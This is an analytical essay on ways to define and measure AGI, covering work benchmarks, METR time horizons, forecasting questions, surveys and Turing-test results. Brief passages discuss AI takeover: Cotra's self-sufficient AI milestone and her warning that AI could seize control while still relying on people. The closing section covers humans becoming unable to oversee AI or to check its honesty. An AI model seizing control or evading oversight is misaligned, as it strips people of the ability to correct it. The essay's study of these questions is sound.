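OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work" but gives no way to check whether a system does. The most direct check would be to give the system a wide range of jobs and count how many it can do.

### Trials on whole jobs

Nils Nilsson's employment test is such a count. To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Nilsson asked only that machines do the jobs acceptably, which is an easier standard than the charter's "outperform", since an employer might accept a bookkeeping program that is slightly worse than the typical bookkeeper.

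A thousand specialised programs could raise the count of jobs AI can do as much as one general system could. Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* argues for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. To measure generality, a tester has to require a single system to do all the jobs it gets credit for.

Nilsson's proposal doesn't specify how to test each job. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) suggests a procedure, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The machine and a skilled professional each get a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that neither has seen before. For example, both might train as call-centre operators and then take calls with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

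Ng keeps the work secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published tests. The training period shows how quickly a system learns a new job.

Passing one trial would be weak evidence about work in general, because a system that can do 60 percent of remote jobs has a 60 percent chance of passing a trial on one job picked at random. To estimate the true share to within about 10 percentage points, a tester would need trials on roughly 100 jobs. Each trial would last days and need skilled people for comparison. That would be expensive, so most researchers have tested pieces of work instead.

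### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in September 2025, comes closest to a sample of the economy. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60 percent of tasks were digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, software developers and mechanical engineers.

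Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Most tasks come with reference files, and the model has to produce finished work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins or ties.

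In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra has no reported result, so it is unclear whether that model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Because ties count in the model's favour, a model that was as good as the experts would score above 50 percent if there were any ties. For example, if graders called a tie in 10 percent of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model would score 55 percent. GPT-5.4 scored well above that, at 83 percent, which means that graders preferred the expert's product in only 17 percent of comparisons. It does not mean that the model could do 83 percent of the work in those occupations.

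### The Remote Labor Index

AI has done much worse on freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, with 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed. The projects include architectural plans, animations, video games, product designs and data analysis. Each has a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

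An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, as a reasonable client would, whether it meets the brief at least as well. In 2025 agents often failed for mundane reasons, such as handing in files that would not open or a video much shorter than the client wanted.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With this many projects, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the improvement.

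Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical work or conversations with the client. Most freelancers talk to their clients, so the projects in even this index are probably tidier than real freelance work.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

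Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, using two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. To time each task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and their attempts failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

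METR estimates a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours long (the square root of 4 × 9). A third person who gave up after eight hours does not count, which makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR also points out that its contractors have never seen the code before, so they probably take longer than someone who works with it every day, which would make tasks look longer than they are.

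For long tasks, METR often estimates how long people take instead of timing them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to the original tasks, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had only estimated times.

METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula can be written as

P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. h is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50 percent.

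### Predicting success on a 40-hour task

Two points are enough to work out the whole curve. 虎嗅网 reported horizons for GPT-6 Astra of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent. At 80 percent the model succeeds four times for every failure, so

(720 minutes ÷ 70 minutes)^b = 4

which gives b = ln 4 ÷ ln 10.29, or about 0.595. For a task of 40 hours,

P = 1 ÷ [1 + (40 ÷ 12)^0.595] = 1 ÷ 3.05, or about 33 percent.

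The curve is rather flat, so making a task more than three times as long reduces success only from 50 to 33 percent. But the flat slope also means that the curve predicts 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 19 seconds. That last figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

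A predicted success rate of 33 percent for 40-hour tasks is an average, so individual tasks may have a higher or lower chance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Trying again would help only with the inconsistent ones.

The 12-hour figure for Astra is doubtful. It comes from a news site rather than METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that did far worse than Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

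METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. With a 27-hour horizon and the same slope, a model would have a 44 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task. Faisal (2026) repeats a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and adds that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

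METR's evaluation put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If these figures and those reported for Astra are right, Astra's 50 percent horizon is about five times as long as GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon is less than three times as long. METR has generally found that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so either Astra is unusually inconsistent or one of its reported figures is wrong.

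### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling the uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for a definition of AGI that sets a threshold, because whether a model meets it depends on the model's horizon rather than the growth rate.

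A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

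Very long time horizons may not mean much. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely divide a month's project. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size.

Astra's curve predicts 56 percent success on an eight-hour task and 33 percent on a 40-hour task. If a 40-hour project were split into five eight-hour tasks, and success on each were independent, the chance of getting all five right without checking would be only 6 percent. Someone who could recognise a failed part and have it redone might do much better than that, and better than 33 percent. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

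### Why the three measurements disagree

GPT-5 is a useful case because testers tried it on all three.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Professional tasks in 44 occupations | Freelance projects | Mostly software tasks |
| Typical human time | 7 hours (mean) | 11.5 hours (median) | Seconds to days |
| Scoring | Blind choice between two products | Judges compare it with the freelancer's work | Mostly automatic |
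| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Later result | 83% (GPT-5.4) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Up to 27 hours |

The freelance projects are longer than the GDPval tasks, but that explains only a little of the difference in results. GPT-5's time-horizon curve predicts 29 percent success on a seven-hour task and 21 percent on an 11.5-hour one. The model did somewhat better than predicted on GDPval and far worse on the freelance projects. Astra also fell short on the freelance projects, completing about 21 percent of the whole set, although its reported horizon implies about 50 percent success on a project of median length.

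The results differ partly because the tests cover different kinds of work. Language models are trained heavily on text and code, which suits METR's tasks and most office documents. Many of the freelance projects require animation, sound or three-dimensional design, where a model has to detect when something looks or sounds wrong. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

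Clear instructions also help models do well on these tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have definite answers, and GDPval's usually explain what the expert wants and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts and left out some of this context, GPT-5 did worse. A person at work could ask a colleague for the missing details. 虎嗅网 described an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers asked for a job-search website. An earlier model built one in 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. A model gets no credit for such a question on a test that allows only one submission.

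OpenAI's internal data suggest how much less often AI agents succeed when the work is untidy. It estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas the reported curve for Astra predicts about 70 percent success on a three-hour task.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for a much larger gap. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes inside Google. Naam says that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But those extrapolations start from scores on a separate capability index, not from METR's own measurements of the models. Astra's reported 70 minutes is about four times OpenAI's 16, which is still a large enough gap to matter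 to an employer.

Results also depend on how the work is graded. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. A grader may prefer a report because it looks good and miss a wrong number in it. METR's automatic scoring gives no credit for presentation or for anything else the scoring program doesn't check. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

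METR has begun testing work that a program cannot score. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. These tasks are too few to show how fast the models are improving.

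The research organisation Epoch AI tried a simpler comparison, giving some of its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One small organisation's work doesn't represent the whole economy, but Epoch's staff know what a good result looks like and had a practical reason to care about it.

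### Covering tasks and covering jobs

Suppose a firm has 20 accountants who all do the same 20 tasks and spend equal time on each, and an AI system can do 17 of those tasks. Task coverage is 85 percent, but job coverage is zero because every accountant still has three tasks that the system cannot do.

The firm could reorganise so that three accountants do all the remaining tasks, which add up to three people's work. If checking the system's output took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the firm would need another 1.7 people, or nearly five in total. A system that cannot do any one accountant's whole job could therefore remove the need for 15 accountants. Nilsson's test would show no progress if it counts whole jobs as they exist today.

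High task coverage can also overstate what a system can do, because a job includes deciding which tasks need doing. 虎嗅网 describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without thinking and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The same AI might have written a good lease summary or staff rota if someone had asked for one. A single shop proves little, but only a trial like this, or Ng's multi-day test, would reveal the problem.

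### What the tests could show about "most" work

Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, out of total American wages of more than $10 trillion. Even if every win or tie proved that a model could do the corresponding share of the work, 83 percent of those workers' pay would be less than a quarter of all wages. The claim that a model can do most paid work therefore depends on assuming that it does about as well in untested occupations, but OpenAI chose these 44 partly because they suit a computer.

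The Remote Labor Index covers only work that clients can buy as a separate project, and METR measures its time horizons mostly on software tasks. All three tests exclude cooking, cleaning, building and most care work. If "most" in the charter refers to working hours across the whole economy, a system could get perfect scores on all of them without meeting the definition.

The tests are more useful for definitions that cover only work at a computer, though a reliable percentage would require a random sample of that work. They are already better at ruling claims out. If the best model fails more than half of ordinary freelance projects, it is hard to argue that it can do nearly everything a remote worker does. The model could still outperform people at most remote work, because freelance design and animation are only a small part of it.

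### Why adoption and employment figures are not a substitute

Employment figures cover every occupation, including physical ones, but they reflect employers' choices as well as what AI can do. A hospital might reject a capable system because it fears lawsuits, and a shop might save money by installing a chatbot that performs worse than its staff. The number of firms using AI can therefore be lower or higher than its abilities would justify.

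Employment also depends on demand. If cheaper accounts attracted enough new clients, the firm with 20 accountants might keep them all, and its payroll would not show that AI was doing 85 percent of their old tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that companies that used AI intensively were more likely to add staff, according to a European Central Bank survey, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected. These findings can both be true of the same technology. Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve or because business is slow, and in either case the figures would not measure what AI can do today.

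Employment data are more useful for checking the tests over several years. If a system passed trials on most jobs but employers kept paying people to do them, researchers would need to find out whether law, cost or custom was slowing its adoption, or whether the trials had missed something the jobs require.

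## How forecasting questions and surveys define AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive needs resolution criteria, which state in advance what evidence will settle it. Some forecasts have none. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades the report's predictions each year, and judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But without a definition of AGI, a grader who agrees with Jensen Huang and one who agrees with Gary Marcus would probably reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

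### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a public forecasting site that combines its users' estimates of when something will happen. Its two main questions about AGI each have at least 1,800 forecasters and require a single system to meet four criteria. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists the easier criteria, which The Decoder likens to things a typical college graduate can easily do. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the page for the harder question, on "general AI". The last column below is a rough judgement, because Metaculus has not ruled on the criteria separately.

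| Question | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| | Score at least 90 percent on Winograd sentences, which test what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score probably met, training limit probably not |
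| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Unmet in February, according to Ethan Mollick |
| General AI | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Not settled by the short tests of 2025 |
| | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware | Probably the hardest |
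| | Average at least 90 percent on a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each | Probably met |
| | Solve at least 90 percent of interview-level programming problems with its first answer | Probably met |

Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only part of the "weakly general" standard AI had not yet met, according to Blockchain News. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test and GPT-3 with solving the Winograd sentences. Those are different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. That may not matter much now, since a newer model could probably do both.

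The SAT criterion is a bigger problem because, taken literally, it would disqualify every leading model, however well the model scored. It excludes models trained on more than ten SAT exams, and developers train their models on much of the internet, which almost certainly contains more than that.

Montezuma's Revenge is an odd test because the player has to time jumps over moving skulls, so a system that thinks for several seconds before each move might fail even if it understood the game perfectly. Assembling the model Ferrari is a reasonable test of robotic hands, but a system that could do every desk job would still fail the "general AI" question if it could not put the car together.

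Nobody can win the silver medal any more. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. Metaculus administrators had to resolve a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the silver medal was the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

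### What the dates depend on

A question with four criteria resolves only when a system has met all four. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of being met by the end of 2028. The chance that all four are met by then is 41 percent (0.8⁴) if they are independent, but still 80 percent if they depend entirely on the same advances. Adding an unrelated criterion therefore makes the forecast date later, even if everyone agrees it is fairly easy to meet.

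In late October 2025, the median forecasts were 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. A year later, they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. By early December 2026, the forecast for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved earlier again, to 15 April 2030.

Over a year of very fast progress, the forecast date for general AI moved about three years closer, but the date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks. One likely reason is that the weakly general AI question, the easier of the two, now depends less on what AI can do than on whether somebody tests a system on an old Atari game and in a discontinued kind of chatbot contest. In October 2026, forecasters' lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their estimates, or may have thought that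 a system already qualified but nobody had published the proof.

Earlier forecasts for the same question were much less stable. The Decoder reported that the forecast date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question had still not resolved by the end of January 2026.

### The Turing test, short and long

The best evidence on the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the source of the 73 percent figure that Chen and colleagues cite in their case for AGI. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the person.

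| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges cannot tell an AI from a person, they should identify the AI as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. They could usually spot ELIZA, which shows that they were not just guessing.

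The persona was a set of instructions to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and does not know much about the world. Without it, GPT-4.5 did only half as well. Jones and Bergen think it makes little difference whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, since a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That seems right if the aim is to test whether AI can pass for a person. The distinction matters more for a definition of AGI, because the persona helped the model by making it seem less capable. Judges who decided that a witness was human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were among those most often right, so a machine that can solve research problems in mathematics has to hide that ability to pass.

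Most judges did not try very hard to test the witnesses' intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but they rarely did either. The median game was eight messages long.

A two-hour test gives judges 24 times as long as a five-minute one. If an AI had a 5 percent chance of giving itself away in any five minutes, it would go undetected in 95 percent of the short tests and 29 percent of the long ones (0.95²⁴). Jones and Bergen's results therefore support the claim that AI can pass the short version, but provide little evidence about the longer test in the "general AI" question. For future work, Jones and Bergen recommend longer tests, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

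The person who wrote that question has since called its criteria out of date and written another, which relies entirely on a strict Turing test. The test must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants must be experts on how AI systems fail. But the pass mark is low. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20 percent of the human participants. If there are five human participants, each of those judges needs to rate the AI above only one of them.

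### Two dates for what looks like the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey's forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the clearest demonstration of how much a question's wording affects the answers.

Some of the researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human matters in itself, and to "think feasibility, not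 adoption".

Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The two dates are 69 years apart, which is strange. If machines can do every task that workers do, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Chance is not a good explanation for the gap, because Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 thought full automation was 122 years away.

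Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations), but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so that should not produce such a large gap either. They say they do not know the cause, and suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
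- Despite the instructions, some may have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers.
- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go.

The instruction about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. It could move the date by 69 years only if respondents thought a lasting setback to science was very likely. The sequence of jobs is a more plausible explanation, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for automating all of them.

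An older survey shows how much the last few tasks can affect a forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid tasks that AI could do. The median respondent gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of being able to do 99 percent within 50 years. If people answering about "every task" pictured nearly every task, while people answering about "all occupations" took "all" literally, their dates could differ by decades.

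The way Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities also affected the forecasts. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for the probability. The researchers could not tell which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

Some of the forecasts have already proved much too slow. The researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years after the survey. Respondents most often named jobs in the category "Computer and Mathematical" as likely to be among the last to be automated.

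### Surveys since then

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026, that defines AGI more precisely. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance.

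The cost limit means that a system could become AGI without getting more capable. A system that did all of this work at six times the cost of people would fail, but it would pass once the developer cut its price by a fifth. The question resolves only when more than half of the panel agree that a system has met the definition. A footnote in the same article instead describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and leaves out the cost limit.

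The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Without that condition the date is later, because the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). On the experts' figures, that happens in about 2057.

| Forecasters | Definition | When they answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
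| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90 percent of tasks in every desk occupation, with a cost limit | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Skilled forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
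| Public forecasters (Metaculus) | Weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Public forecasters (Metaculus) | General AI | December 2026 | April 2030 |

Definitions don't explain all of these differences, because the groups contain different people, who answered at different times. For example, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every *cognitive* task, 17 years earlier than Grace and colleagues' date for every task. But people who choose to take a survey about rapid AI progress may well expect faster progress than others do.

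Some evidence also suggests that the experts in the 2026 survey expected too little progress. They predicted that the best model would have an 80 percent time horizon of about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, METR had measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for one model.

### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage tried a simpler approach and bet, at 10:1 odds, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

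1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and answer questions about the characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
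7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries that change a field and merit a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The bet still has a year to run. The strongest evidence in AI's favor comes from games and proofs. GPT-6 Astra can learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI used it to put the Navier–Stokes proof into computer-checkable form. Neither result is quite conclusive, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial games, and converting one proof doesn't show that AI can convert any given proof.

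The bet allows only two failures, so to win, AI must complete at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, which very few people could do. The list therefore works better as a bet on how far AI will get than as a test of general intelligence.

One reader asked about repeatability. The terms do not say how many legal briefs a model has to write, so a model that invents a case in every tenth brief can still produce a perfect one for the judges. Marcus replied to other comments that the judges have "broad discretion" and that a film with an ambiguous ending need not have a single right answer. Discretion should prevent silly verdicts, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what the technology will be able to do.

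### Replacing AGI with other milestones

Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI. In January 2026, she responded in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model could not run a profitable vending machine, but she did not find the argument very interesting. People interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" so differently that two forecasters can agree on the words and still expect completely different futures.

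Cotra would rather forecast a "self-sufficient AI population", in which AI systems and the robots, factories and power stations they depend on could keep running and making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

Cotra chose this milestone because of a professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would soon shut down. The milestone also reveals disagreements, because someone who thinks AGI is already here may find it absurd that AI could run a whole industrial economy by 2036.

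The milestone depends on both what AI can do and what people build. If companies kept using human workers to repair power stations, AI that could do the repairs might still not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can, and she thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her that is worth discussing.

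It would be hard to say exactly when AI had become able to manage without people, since nobody can remove all the humans to check. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and it is unclear whether AI needs them to. Cotra also warns against waiting for this milestone before taking safety measures, because AI might be able to take control while still relying on people for physical work.

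Forecasts made for other purposes need other milestones. For example, the AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", which Lee describes as AI able to take over the coding at an AI company. This milestone would be more useful to someone worried about how fast AI research might accelerate, and a company could check whether AI had reached it by looking at its own work.

A vague term can still be useful. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a vague target can be clear from afar and unclear up close. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought general AI was about 50 years away, so a three-year disagreement about the criteria would have changed the wait by only 6 percent. By October 2026, their median forecasts put weakly general AI ten months away and general AI four years away, so choosing the stricter criteria made the wait almost five times as long.

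The event being forecast can be poorly defined even when it is expected to be decades away. In Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast by 69 years.

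## AGI as the point where people can no longer find the errors

A definition based on human oversight would place AGI at the point where having people check a system's work stops helping. This could mean either that people can no longer tell its wrong outputs from its right ones, or that their checking no longer improves the result. Both versions are defined for a given set of tasks, overseers, tools and time limits.

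In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between error detection and synergy as goals of human oversight, though they are not defining AGI. Error detection means noticing bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy is more demanding because it requires people and AI to do better together than either would alone.

Testing whether people can tell wrong outputs from right ones requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer flags. Flags are useful only if the detection rate is higher than the false alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, the flags are no more informative than random ones. For example, an overseer who flags everything catches every error but also flags every right output, so both rates are 100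 percent.

Whether people can find a system's errors also depends on their skill, time and tools. Failure to find them is therefore evidence of general intelligence only if it holds across most kinds of cognitive work, and for expert overseers with good tools and plenty of time. Otherwise, a narrow tool such as a spelling checker could count as AGI because its reviewer was too tired to notice its mistakes.

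Mitropolsky (2026) notes that a machine also passes the Turing test if people do no better than chance. But under this definition the overseer has to tell wrong answers from right ones, so seeming human doesn't help a machine pass.

### Who came closest to proposing it

Nobody appears to have published a definition of AGI as the point where people can no longer find an AI's errors, though several authors have come close. The definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) refer to the human brain, paid work, generality and, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, profits.

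Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes "full" AGI as doing everything the most capable people do, "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". But needing no oversight is different from being impossible to oversee. A pocket calculator needs no oversight because it is almost always right, yet anyone with a pencil could find its mistakes. A system could also badly need oversight that nobody is able to provide.

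OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". In a footnote, the company explained that it wrote about superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly.

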